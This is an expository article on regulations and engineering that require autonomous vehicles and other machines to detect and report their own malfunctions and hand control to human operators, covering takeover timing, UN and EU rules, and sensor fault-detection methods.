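# Requiring autonomous systems to report their own malfunction and hand control back to a human operator

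## What the requirement asks for and why it is hard to meet

Many rules and designs for autonomous machines require them to report their own malfunctions and hand control back to a human operator. The requirement applies to cars that drive themselves on motorways, aircraft under autopilot, remotely supervised vehicle fleets and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It lets engineers put a machine into service before it can handle every failure alone, because a person handles the rest. For this to work, the machine has to detect its own failure and the person has to be ready to take over in time.

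Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads a book, and the radar behind the front bumper fails. The car can still follow the lane with its cameras, but it has lost its best measure of the distance to whatever is in front, and traffic is at a standstill a few hundred metres ahead. The driver now has to put the book down, look up, understand the scene, take the wheel and brake. Manufacturers are planning for drivers like this one. General Motors intends to launch a system in 2028 that lets the driver look at a laptop, take a meeting or watch a film, according to the Associated Press article *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026).

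### Four duties and one clock

The requirement is that the car detect a malfunction, report it, ask a human to take over, and stay safe until someone has control. A car can do some of these things and still fail to protect its occupant.

Detection comes first because the other duties depend on it. A malfunction is any state in which the machine can no longer do its task as specified, such as when its radar is dead or its software mistakes a lorry for a bridge. A monitor, a component that checks whether another component works properly, can detect a dead radar fairly easily, but it may find no fault when the radar works and the software misreads its signal. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a technical report on human performance in automated driving, uses the term "silent system failure" for a limitation that the system neither recognises nor communicates, whether it comes from an internal fault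 or a misreading of the surroundings.

Reporting a malfunction is different from requesting a takeover. A warning lamp for a weak battery is a report, and nobody needs to act on it for an hour. A takeover request means a person should resume control now. ISO's term for this is "request to intervene", and the term in UN and British rules is "transition demand". A chime that gives no reason leaves the operator to work out whether to steer or brake. A request made when no malfunction or hazard requires it is a false alarm, and a monitor set to catch every problem will produce many of them.

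The car must stay safe from the time it issues a takeover request until the person responds. If the person does not respond, the car must also stay safe while it makes a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

All of this has to fit into the time that the failure leaves:

*detection time + alerting time + takeover time + time to stabilise ≤ time until harm*

Detection time runs from the malfunction until the monitor has established the fault, and alerting time runs from then until the car has issued the request. Takeover time is how long the person then needs to resume control. ISO describes this as a sensory, motor and cognitive change, with observable markers such as breaking off the other task, looking at the road, and putting hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. The person may still drive worse than their own average for a while afterwards, and the last term on the left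 stands for this control stabilisation phase. Time until harm runs from the malfunction to the last moment when a competent action would still prevent the accident.

A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres each second. Suppose, for illustration, that the queue is 480 metres away when the radar fails. Hard braking from that speed takes about 80 metres, which leaves 400 metres, or 11 seconds. Suppose also that the monitor takes 1 second to confirm the fault, the car takes half a second to sound the alarm, and the person reading takes 6 seconds to take over and 3 more to settle. The total is 10.5 seconds, which is just short enough. If the monitor takes 2 seconds, the total rises to 11.5 and the handover finishes too late, even though the person responds just as quickly. The monitor's extra second shortens the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment by which the person must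 be in control.

Steering failures are much worse because they leave so little time. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 130 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide. If it points one degree off course, it drifts sideways at 0.63 metres per second and starts to cross the line after about a second and a half. A person who is reading will not take over in that time, however good the alarm. The car can extend the time available, which is the right-hand side of the condition, by slowing down or by using a second steering system to hold the lane while the person gets ready.

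### Which levels of automation depend on the person

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's standard levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The three levels that matter here differ in who provides the fallback, which is the response when the system cannot continue.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the person supervises throughout. General Motors' current Super Cruise works this way, with hands off the wheel and eyes on the road. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes plans a similar system for approved American highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The person must also notice when the system makes a mistake. In ISO's example, a car follows invalid lane markings through roadworks without asking the driver to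 take over, and the driver sees the mistake and takes the wheel.

At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, and the person becomes a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback under the road, weather and speed conditions its makers designed it for. The border between the two levels is not entirely sharp. When SAE International announced the 2021 revision, it noted that a Level 3 system may have some automated fallback and a Level 4 system may issue some alerts.

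The requirement is therefore hardest to meet at Level 3. ISO classifies a system's limits by how much time they leave for a takeover. A motorway exit is known well in advance. A construction site that the system cannot handle leaves some time, and ISO treats this middle category as central to Level 3. Short-term limits call for immediate takeover and belong to Level 2, where the driver is already watching. But a radar can fail without warning, and a Level 3 car then needs enough spare equipment to keep driving while the driver prepares to take over. ISO does expect systems from Level 3 upwards to continue for a specified period after the request, perhaps in a degraded form. It also expects them to recognise all of their own limits, which would require perfect detection, but the ISO document is informative and not binding.

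Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 is worth pursuing. In 2023, Mercedes began selling the first approved Level 3 system in the United States, which worked at speeds up to about 40 mph. It is now backing away from Level 3 in favour of a better Level 2 and, after 2030, Level 4. Mercedes says a system confined to slow traffic was of little use to customers, as Motor1 reported in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. But the low speed also made the timing comfortable, since a car travelling at 40 mph takes 22 seconds to cover the 400 metres in the example, instead of 11. Volkswagen, by contrast, has a permit to test Level 3 cars in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

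### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument against relying on the human operator is older than any of these cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Operators must still handle the hard moments, but they lose the easy ones that used to give them practice.

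Bainbridge observed that physical skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become a novice again. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An out-of-practice operator who takes over cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also require more skill than average because they happen when something is already wrong.

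An operator who takes over also needs to know what the system is currently doing, and learning this takes time. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who has been reading while the car drives itself on the motorway has only seconds.

Instructing operators to keep watching for malfunctions is not enough. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A good controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting each small deviation, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. A car that steers steadily against a slowly deflating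 tyre would hide the fault in this way. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

The paper recommends that a machine shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that operators get regular hands-on control or simulator practice. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge held that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

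Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of trained operators and ran no experiment on drivers, so her argument applies only partly to cars. Most owners of a Level 3 car still drive by hand on other roads, which maintains their basic skill. A car can also stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. But private drivers have no employer to schedule simulator sessions, and Bainbridge's point about situational knowledge applies to them in full.

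### The automated highway studies

In the 1990s, American engineers had to decide how far to trust drivers when the Federal Highway Administration hired fifteen teams of contractors to study an automated highway. Equipped cars would travel in reserved lanes under automatic control, divided between the car and the roadside. Delco, Raytheon and Rockwell each wrote a report on malfunctions.

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Malfunction Management and Analysis* (1994), Delco's engineers listed about 70 malfunctions, graded them as warning, serious or critical, and found that five sets of immediate actions covered them all. A car might move to the breakdown lane, brake at once in its own lane, or leave at the next exit. Most of these plans listed "No action" for the operator. When a failure required manual steering, the driver took over after the car had stopped. The engineers limited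 the driver's role because driver studies had found long reaction times, and because accidents had occurred in which drivers who had been in control all along still overreacted to a blowout. They would involve the driver only if the car could first stop completely or keep running almost normally until the driver was ready. However, they thought a driver might help detect hazards, for instance by anticipating an animal at the roadside.

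The Delco team gave each malfunction a severity index from 0 to 10 for damage and another for the complexity of what the operator had to do, multiplied them by weights of 9 and 8 respectively, and added the results. An engine that stopped scored 9, jammed steering 72, and the loss of the computer that kept the car in its lane 98. The weights are judgements, and Delco offered the totals only for ranking, but the ranking agrees with the drift calculation above. The team found no adequate backup for steering, human or automatic, and concluded that designers had to prevent such failures altogether.

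In the Federal Highway Administration's *Malfunction Management and Analysis* (1995), a Raytheon team considered a car with two independent lane-keeping systems, one that followed magnetic nails in the road and one that read the lane markings optically. They supposed that the optical system had failed and rated each possible response by the state it would lead to and the risks of the transition. Switching to the magnetic system restored normal operation with minor concerns. Returning the steering to the driver led to a tolerable state, but the transition was a severe safety concern because the notice could be sudden and the driver might not be fit to steer. The team still wanted drivers to help spot faults in the early, partly automated stages, but relied on built-in redundancy for time-critical functions.

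Rockwell's engineers worried about planned handovers. In the Federal Highway Administration's *AHS PSA Malfunction Management and Analysis* (1996), they gave the highest safety severity in all four automated highway designs they examined to a driver's failure to handle the car manually on leaving the system. They wrote that getting this exit phase right "could make or break" the system. They proposed an extra "Stop" function for failures of speed control, steering and handover, but conceded that a highway on which cars kept stopping would soon lose its users. They also wanted driver training to be part of the design from the start.

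None of the three teams had a working highway to test, and Rockwell called its own ratings subjective, but their separate analyses all concluded that a driver could not serve as the backup for a sudden failure. Their plans come closest to a modern Level 3 takeover in two of Delco's three designs, when a car loses contact with the roadside. The car slows to a safe default speed, returns to manual control when the driver is ready, and stops in its lane if the driver is not capable. The Federal Highway Administration's Delco report lists the operator's capability to assume manual control under "Issues" for that case.

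## Which conditions the rules require a machine to report

Delco's engineers listed malfunctions for a highway that had not been built, whereas a carmaker today starts from the law. For Level 3 cars, the main text is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer the car and control its speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. While active, the system must manage every situation, including failures, and recognise every situation in which the driver needs to take over.

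The regulation defines categories of situations and the response each requires, but it doesn't list every situation. The manufacturer declares which types of situation will make the car issue a takeover request, and must justify its choices to the technical service, the body that examines the car for the approval authority. Drawing up the list means deciding which category each event that could end automated driving falls into.

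### Events and failures

A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must request that the driver take over early enough that it can still complete a minimum risk manoeuvre and stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, with the regulation's minimum wait of 10 seconds for the driver and its normal limit on braking, the car must make the request more than 500 metres before the exit.

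An unplanned event is one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. At that point it has reached the limit of its operating conditions, though nothing in it has broken.

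A failure is a fault in the lane keeping system itself, such as a sensor that stops working or the loss of data the car needs to calculate its path. If the failure affects the system's ability to meet the regulation, the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the failure. It must also separately alert the driver to the failure with at least a visual signal.

The condition about the system's ability is open to interpretation. Suppose a car has two front radars and either can do the whole job. If one fails, the car can still do everything the regulation requires, so the manufacturer could argue that a warning is enough and no takeover is necessary. The technical service would then ask what happens if the second radar fails a minute later.

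When a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself rather than ask the driver to take over, and it must keep operating after the danger has passed. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The regulation recognizes that a car cannot avoid every such collision, but it forbids the system to switch itself off because the situation is difficult, so a manufacturer cannot use the takeover request to hand control to the driver just before a crash.

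### Why one dead sensor is usually not "severe"

The United Nations regulation has two further categories for the worst failures. A severe failure of the lane keeping system affects safe operation and is very unlikely to occur, with a probability as low as engineers accept for an essential component such as an electronic control unit. A severe vehicle failure is an electrical or mechanical fault that would also affect a human driver, such as a loss of power, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. In both cases the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, but it must still aim to make a safe takeover possible.

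A single failed sensor counts as severe only when something else also affects safe operation. The regulation doesn't explain why, but its structure suggests that the limit stops manufacturers from leaving out backup sensors. After a severe failure, the car may skip the waiting period and is excused if it no longer meets the other requirements. Sensors sit behind bumpers and windscreens in all weathers, so manufacturers have to expect some to fail. If every such failure were severe, a manufacturer could fit one radar with no backup and let the car brake to a halt in traffic when the radar failed. Because a sensor failure on its own isn't severe, the car has to keep driving while the driver gets ready, and it needs other sensors to do that. Raytheon's team relied on the same kind of redundancy for its automated highway.

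If the radar fails on a dry afternoon, the cameras still work, so the car issues a takeover request and drives on. It will probably have to slow down, because the regulation ties its maximum operating speed to what the sensors can currently perceive. If the radar fails in a cloudburst that also blinds the cameras, the rain is the additional influence, and the car may be justified in stopping immediately. Manufacturers have to declare in advance which failures will make the car stop immediately, so they cannot claim the exemption after the fact.

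### Self-checks and the less obvious triggers

The car must issue a request when it detects a failure, which may be some time after the failure occurred. An immediate request shortens the alerting time in the previous section's timing condition, but not the detection time. The regulation addresses detection separately by requiring the system to continuously check itself for failures and to check the detection range of its sensors. After the car starts, for instance, the system should have detected at least one object at or beyond the distance the manufacturer declared.

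The range check matters because a sensor can have no electrical fault and still perform badly. A radar covered in slush may return a clean signal and detect objects only half as far away as it should. However, a car that detects a lorry at 200 metres and mistakes it for a bridge still passes the check. The general duty to recognise every situation that calls for a takeover formally covers this failure, but the car cannot report an error it has not detected.

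The car must also request a takeover for reasons unrelated to its sensors. It may activate the system only if certain conditions hold, including a driver who is seated, belted and available to take over, a suitable road, and a working data recorder. In general, it must issue a takeover request as soon as one of these conditions lapses, so a car whose recorder fails must request a takeover even if it is driving well. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the belt, leaves the seat for more than a second, or seems to have fallen asleep and does not react to a warning. The rules therefore require the car to monitor the driver as well as its own equipment, since either can fail.

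A collision that calls for a response, such as stopping, is another trigger, as is deliberately pressing the brake or accelerator, or using the indicator. A driver who does one of these last three things may want control, so the car has to determine who is driving.

### Vehicles with nobody to take over

Under Regulation 157, the system calls the driver first and stops the car only if the driver does not take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) reverses this order for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area, lorries or buses on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. An operator on board or at a remote site may ask the vehicle to stop or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it in that role. A vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between automated and manual driving only at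 a standstill. So when the vehicle reaches the limit of its operating conditions, it stops and warns the operator, if there is one.

The European regulation distinguishes faults from failures, while Regulation 157 does not. A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when a component or system stops doing what its designers intended. For example, a cracked solder joint in a radar is a fault, and it causes a failure when the joint opens and the signal disappears. The vehicle must diagnose both, which gives it a chance to act on a fault before it causes a failure.

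When the vehicle finds a fault or failure, it must evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If the problem does not significantly compromise performance, the vehicle must respond safely and may continue. If the problem prevents it from driving, it must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. As soon as it detects "major failures", it must signal them to the occupants, to any operator and, with hazard lights for example, to other road users. Once stopped, the vehicle may move again only after its own checks, the operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.

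The regulation's definitions do not include "major failure". Instead, the manufacturer documents the conditions in which the vehicle will send a request to an operator and writes instructions for failures into the operating manual. As with Regulation 157, the manufacturer specifies most of the conditions within the categories set by law.

The rules do not clearly cover perception errors. The European Commission defines "malfunctioning behaviour" broadly, to include any unintended behaviour of a component, and the vehicle must detect and respond to it. Under the definition of operational safety, however, false and missed detections are hazards that arise without system faults, as are fog, rain and glare. The duty of self-diagnosis covers faults and failures. On a narrow reading, a vehicle that overlooks a cyclist therefore has nothing to diagnose, and the manufacturer must address the risk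 through design and validation before the vehicle goes on the road.

The text is more specific about operating conditions. The vehicle has to recognise rain, snow, fog, the time of day, the light, the lane markings, the type of road and, where relevant, its geographical area. It also has to anticipate when it will leave its operating conditions, so that it can stop before entering a fog bank, for example.

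In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The regulation was a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas an earlier scheme had capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. The general duties to diagnose and signal failures are unchanged, but the annex also requires the car to go directly to its stopped state when it recognises damage to itself or misuse.

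The annex also addresses false alarms caused by brief drift in satellite or sensor positioning, which can place a car outside the garage when it is still inside. If the car then confirms that it is within its permitted area, the error is not a reason to stop, and the car may continue at once. Because a parking garage can supply some of the sensors the car relies on, the annex includes tests in which an examiner cuts the wireless link, disconnects a sensor in the car's path or induces a fault in the garage's own equipment. In the wireless test, the examiner may have to wait until the car determines that the link is permanently lost, because a brief dropout does not count as a failure.

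### The 2026 United Nations rules

Both regulations cover narrow uses. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in general on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, most of which approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

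Neither text is binding everywhere yet. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the parties do so. That puts the date at the end of January 2027, although UN News expected entry into force within about a month. Each government decides how much of the global technical regulation to carry into national law, and one that cannot adopt it explains why in writing, according to the American road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

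Regulation 185 uses the phrase "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" for what the system must deal with. The three terms do not differ in meaning, according to a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Under that explanation, the phrase covers any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operating conditions. It includes warning signals from the vehicle's other systems, problems a driver would perceive without a warning signal, and faults inside the driving system itself.

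An attentive driver notices faults in the middle group, such as a wheel that has begun to wobble, a smell of burning or a pull to one side, even if no warning lamp lights up. A driver who is reading may notice none of them, and an empty vehicle has nobody to notice them. The slowly deflating tyre in the previous section poses the same problem. A manufacturer that follows the proposed explanation would have to find out what drivers detect through the seat and the steering wheel, and give the machine a way to detect it. The resulting list of conditions would be longer than the one most engineers would produce by going through the driving system part by part.

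What the vehicle does next depends on whether its feature has a fallback user. The drafts call a feature ADSF-1 if it relies on a fallback user and ADSF-2 if it does not, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Either kind may have to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a safe stop. A British working paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the reasons for such a stop as collisions, faults, a remotely ordered shutdown, leaving the operating conditions and a fallback user who fails to take over.

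The rules also cover what a user needs to know before anything goes wrong. Under a proposed explanation from the spring of 2026, also in GlobalAutoRegs, one paragraph requires that the user continuously receive enough information to take over, for instance through ambient lighting or a change in dashboard colour. A coloured dashboard conveys only a little of the situational knowledge that Bainbridge thought an operator needs.

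In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed amendments to fill what they saw as gaps in the text on handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. One would require a vehicle with a fallback user to stop by itself when there is too little time for a safe handover. Another would require a visual signal together with a sound or vibration throughout the handover, which Regulation 157 has long required in similar form. A third would require the vehicle to notify the user promptly when it has broken off a handover, and to give the reason. They also noted that the existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Without a defined start, it is hard to measure whether the person had enough time.

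### A safety case instead of fixed numbers

These gaps result partly from the method of regulation. Regulation 157 attaches a fixed response, and often a fixed number, to each category. The 2026 rules rely on a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance limits in the January 2026 draft of the global regulation, though the regulation contains general requirements. For example, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and must tell a user immediately whether an attempt to switch it on has worked.

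In the dead radar example, an examiner applying Regulation 157 only has to check that the car asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the failure, because the failure affects the system's ability. Under a safety case, the manufacturer identifies the loss of the radar as a hazard and might claim that the risk stays acceptable if the car drops to 80 km/h and asks the driver to take over. It supports the claim with simulations, track tests and road trials, and the examiner has to judge whether that evidence supports it. Another manufacturer may reach a different answer for a car with different sensors.

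The argument for the newer method is that no single set of numbers suits a motorway car, a city taxi and a driverless lorry. Even the numbers for lane keeping on motorways needed revision. Regulation 157 began with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the amended version allows 130 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. A safety case can also cover unusual conditions that rule-makers did not foresee.

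But a safety case covers only the hazards the manufacturer has listed, so a condition it overlooked will have no planned response. This approach also depends more on the quality of the examination, and the guidance does not always help the examiner. In the spring of 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how much testing of the fallback response is sufficient, and the revised wording dropped references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 also identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them. Fixed rules seem the better choice for triggers as basic as a failed sensor or an unbelted driver, since there is little reason to treat these differently from one manufacturer to another.

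China has combined the two methods. Its delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published the rule as the mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

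According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the Chinese standard has a Level 3 car make a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over or a "safety case condition" occurs. The latter presumably means a condition that the manufacturer's safety case identifies as requiring a stop. The car must be able to change lanes and should aim for the roadside, but it may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. The severity of a failure therefore determines where the car stops, and under Regulation 157 it also determines how soon the car may begin to stop. Similar requirements apply to a Level 4 vehicle, except those involving a fallback user.

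### Machinery, AI systems, ships and weapons

Outside road traffic, legislators have been less consistent about whether a machine must report anything. EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, comes closest to the car rules. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles, and where relevant requires a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The machine must alert this supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

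Here, the machine must report a situation that needs a person, whether or not a part has broken. A driverless tractor stuck in mud may have to raise an alert even if every component is working. The function allows the supervisor only to start or stop the machine or bring it to a safe position and state, not to drive it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on human overseers, rather than the system itself, to detect malfunctions. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for recruitment and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A system that never raises an alarm could comply if it displays its outputs clearly and a competent overseer has a fair chance of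 noticing when they go wrong. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance counts against relying on human monitoring for long, uneventful periods, and the article itself requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars; the Act leaves the detailed requirements for them to vehicle legislation.

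The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships for 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. Its drafts use an "operational envelope", the conditions in which the ship can operate safely in a given mode, and "fallback states" that the ship enters when it cannot stay within the envelope. The approach resembles the European rules for driverless vehicles, but a ship cannot always stop safely. A ship without propulsion is a hazard in a busy strait or near rocks in a strong current, so designers need several fallback states. The alert may need to reach people on board or in a remote operations centre.

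The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon completes engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or seek further input from an operator before continuing. This applies even when every component works, for example if the weapon runs out of time or leaves the permitted area. The weapon must detect that it has left its limits, however, which is difficult if the fault lies in its own navigation. A weapon that terminates the engagement meets the requirement without seeking operator input. A separate provision requires the operator's interface to give transparent feedback on the system's status.

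The table lists the main duties. In its last column, "yes" means the machine itself must raise a signal, and "no" means a person must be able to notice the problem.

| Rule | Trigger | Who is told | Required response | Must the machine report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Driver | Takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the event | Yes |
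| UN Regulation 157 | Unplanned event, such as missing lane markings | Driver | Takeover request on detection | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Failure that affects the system's ability, such as a dead sensor | Driver | Failure signal and immediate takeover request; car keeps driving meanwhile | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Driver; other road users once the manoeuvre starts | Minimum risk manoeuvre may start at once; car still aims to allow a takeover | Yes |
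| UN Regulation 157 | Driver absent, unbelted or unavailable | Driver | Takeover request, after a warning if the driver is unavailable | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426 | Major failure | Occupants, any operator, other road users | Immediate signal; stop if the vehicle cannot perform the driving task | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426 | Edge of operating conditions | Any operator | Stop and warning | Yes |
| EU 2022/1426, valet parking annex of 2026 | Recognised damage or misuse | Occupants and other road users, under the general rule on stops | Direct move to the stopped state | Yes |
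| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Any loss of the ability to drive within the operating conditions | Fallback user, if the feature has one | Handover or safe stop, as the safety case justifies | Yes, with details left largely to the manufacturer |
| China's GB 44721-2026 (Level 3) | Fallback user does not take over, or a safety case condition occurs | Other road users, by hazard lights | Stop at the roadside, or in lane after some severe failures | Yes |
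| EU Machinery Regulation | Unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs intervention | Remote supervisor | Alert; supervisor can stop the machine or make it safe | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Anomaly, dysfunction or unexpected performance | Nobody automatically; the overseer must be able to detect it | Overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | No |
| Draft code for autonomous ships | Ship cannot stay within its operational envelope | Crew or remote operations centre | Move to a fallback state | Yes |
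| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits | Operator, if the weapon seeks input | Terminate, or seek input before continuing | Only if it does not terminate |

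## Detecting faults in sensors, computers and actuators

Regulation 157 requires a car to issue a takeover request as soon as it detects a failure, but the manufacturer has to work out how to detect one. Most detection methods are older than automated driving. Each compares what a part is doing with what it should be doing, using a clock, a physical limit, another part or a calculation as the reference.

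In the Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1995), a team from the research company Battelle described many of the automated highway's systems as a chain of sensor, communication link, control unit and actuator, the motor or valve that carries out the command. Any of these can fail, and so can the connections between them. A radar can pass a thorough self-test even when the cable between it and the computer is broken.

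### Timers and plausibility checks

The simplest monitor is a watchdog timer, a small circuit that counts down to zero unless the main program resets it. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and the circuit restarts the computer or hands over to a backup. With a 50-millisecond timer, a car at 130 km/h travels at most 1.8 metres between the freeze and its detection. But the timer does not detect a wrong steering angle if the program that calculated it still resets the timer on schedule.

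*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposes giving a machine a "self model", a description of how each of its components should behave. In their example, a sensor should send an update 20 times a second. If the rate drops to 10, the machine can infer a malfunction and notify the operator, change its task or stop using the sensor. They note that the problem is often harder when the updates arrive on time but the data are wrong, for instance because the sensor has lost its calibration.

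A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative distance. A plausibility check looks at how values change or fit together. If the radar's measured distance to the vehicle ahead drops from 60 metres to 20 in a tenth of a second, the same vehicle would have to be closing at 400 metres per second, too fast for any car. The radar may be faulty, or another car may have cut in. Engineers therefore have to allow for ordinary events that look like faults, and each allowance makes the check miss some real faults.

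### Why two channels detect a fault and three can locate it

Comparing a sensor or computer with a second channel, meaning another one that does the same job, catches errors that look plausible. If one speed sensor reads 130 km/h and another reads 118, both values are reasonable for a motorway, but they cannot both be right. The difference reveals a fault but does not show which sensor has it.

If a third sensor reads 129, it differs from the first by 1 and from the second by 11, while the first and second differ by 12. If only one sensor has failed, it must be the second, because both large differences involve it. The car can also use the middle reading, here 129, which stays close to the truth whichever single sensor fails.

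Two healthy sensors measuring the same quantity usually give slightly different readings. If each reading scatters independently around the true value with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. The threshold for declaring a fault has to be several times larger than that to avoid false alarms, so faults smaller than the threshold go unnoticed.

Two channels are enough for a machine that can safely switch off when they disagree. A Level 3 car has to keep steering while the driver gets ready to take over, so its two steering computers can't both shut down. It needs a third channel, or a self-test good enough to show which of the two has failed. Extra channels add cost and weight, so designers use them selectively. Battelle's team recommended redundancy for 11 of the 26 major elements of its automated highway, and three levels for only one,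 the element that controls traffic in each zone.

### Residuals

A calculation can sometimes take the place of another sensor. The residual is the gap between what a model predicts and what a sensor reads:

*residual = measured value − predicted value*

Suppose a car's radar measures a lorry 60 metres ahead, and the car is closing on it at 5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later the distance should be 59.5 metres. If the radar reads 63, the residual (the difference between the measured and expected distances) is 3.5 metres. If the usual scatter is only 20 centimetres, a residual that large means something is wrong.

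Residuals are especially useful for actuators, which often have no duplicate. If the computer commands the brakes to slow the car at 3 m/s² and the wheel sensors show only 1.8, the brakes may be failing, but the road may also be icy or steep, or the car may be towing a trailer. The model has to include the slope and the load before the monitor can attribute the shortfall to the brakes.

Slow faults are harder to detect. If the model predicts each reading from the previous one, and the radar drifts by 1 centimetre per reading, every residual is only 1 centimetre, too small to trigger an alarm. At 20 readings a second, the radar's error reaches 10 metres after 50 seconds. The usual remedies are to add up small residuals over time, or to predict the reading from a different sensor. Monitoring the controller's steering corrections also helps detect the slowly deflating tyre in Bainbridge's argument.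 On a straight, level road the average correction should be close to zero, so a correction that keeps growing over several minutes reveals the fault the steering has been masking. A crosswind can cause the same pattern, though usually not for as long.

### Integrity in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation for aircraft is the most fully developed example of a system that must report when it is unreliable. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the standard. Its *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018) defines integrity as a measure of the trust users can place in the information, including the system's ability to give timely and valid warnings. A navigation system that is accurate nearly all the time can therefore still have poor integrity if it gives no warning when it is wrong.

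The alert limit is the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert. The time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the alert. It limits the combined detection time and alerting time, the first two terms of the timing condition in the opening section. Both the alert limit and the time-to-alert become tighter as the aircraft nears the ground.

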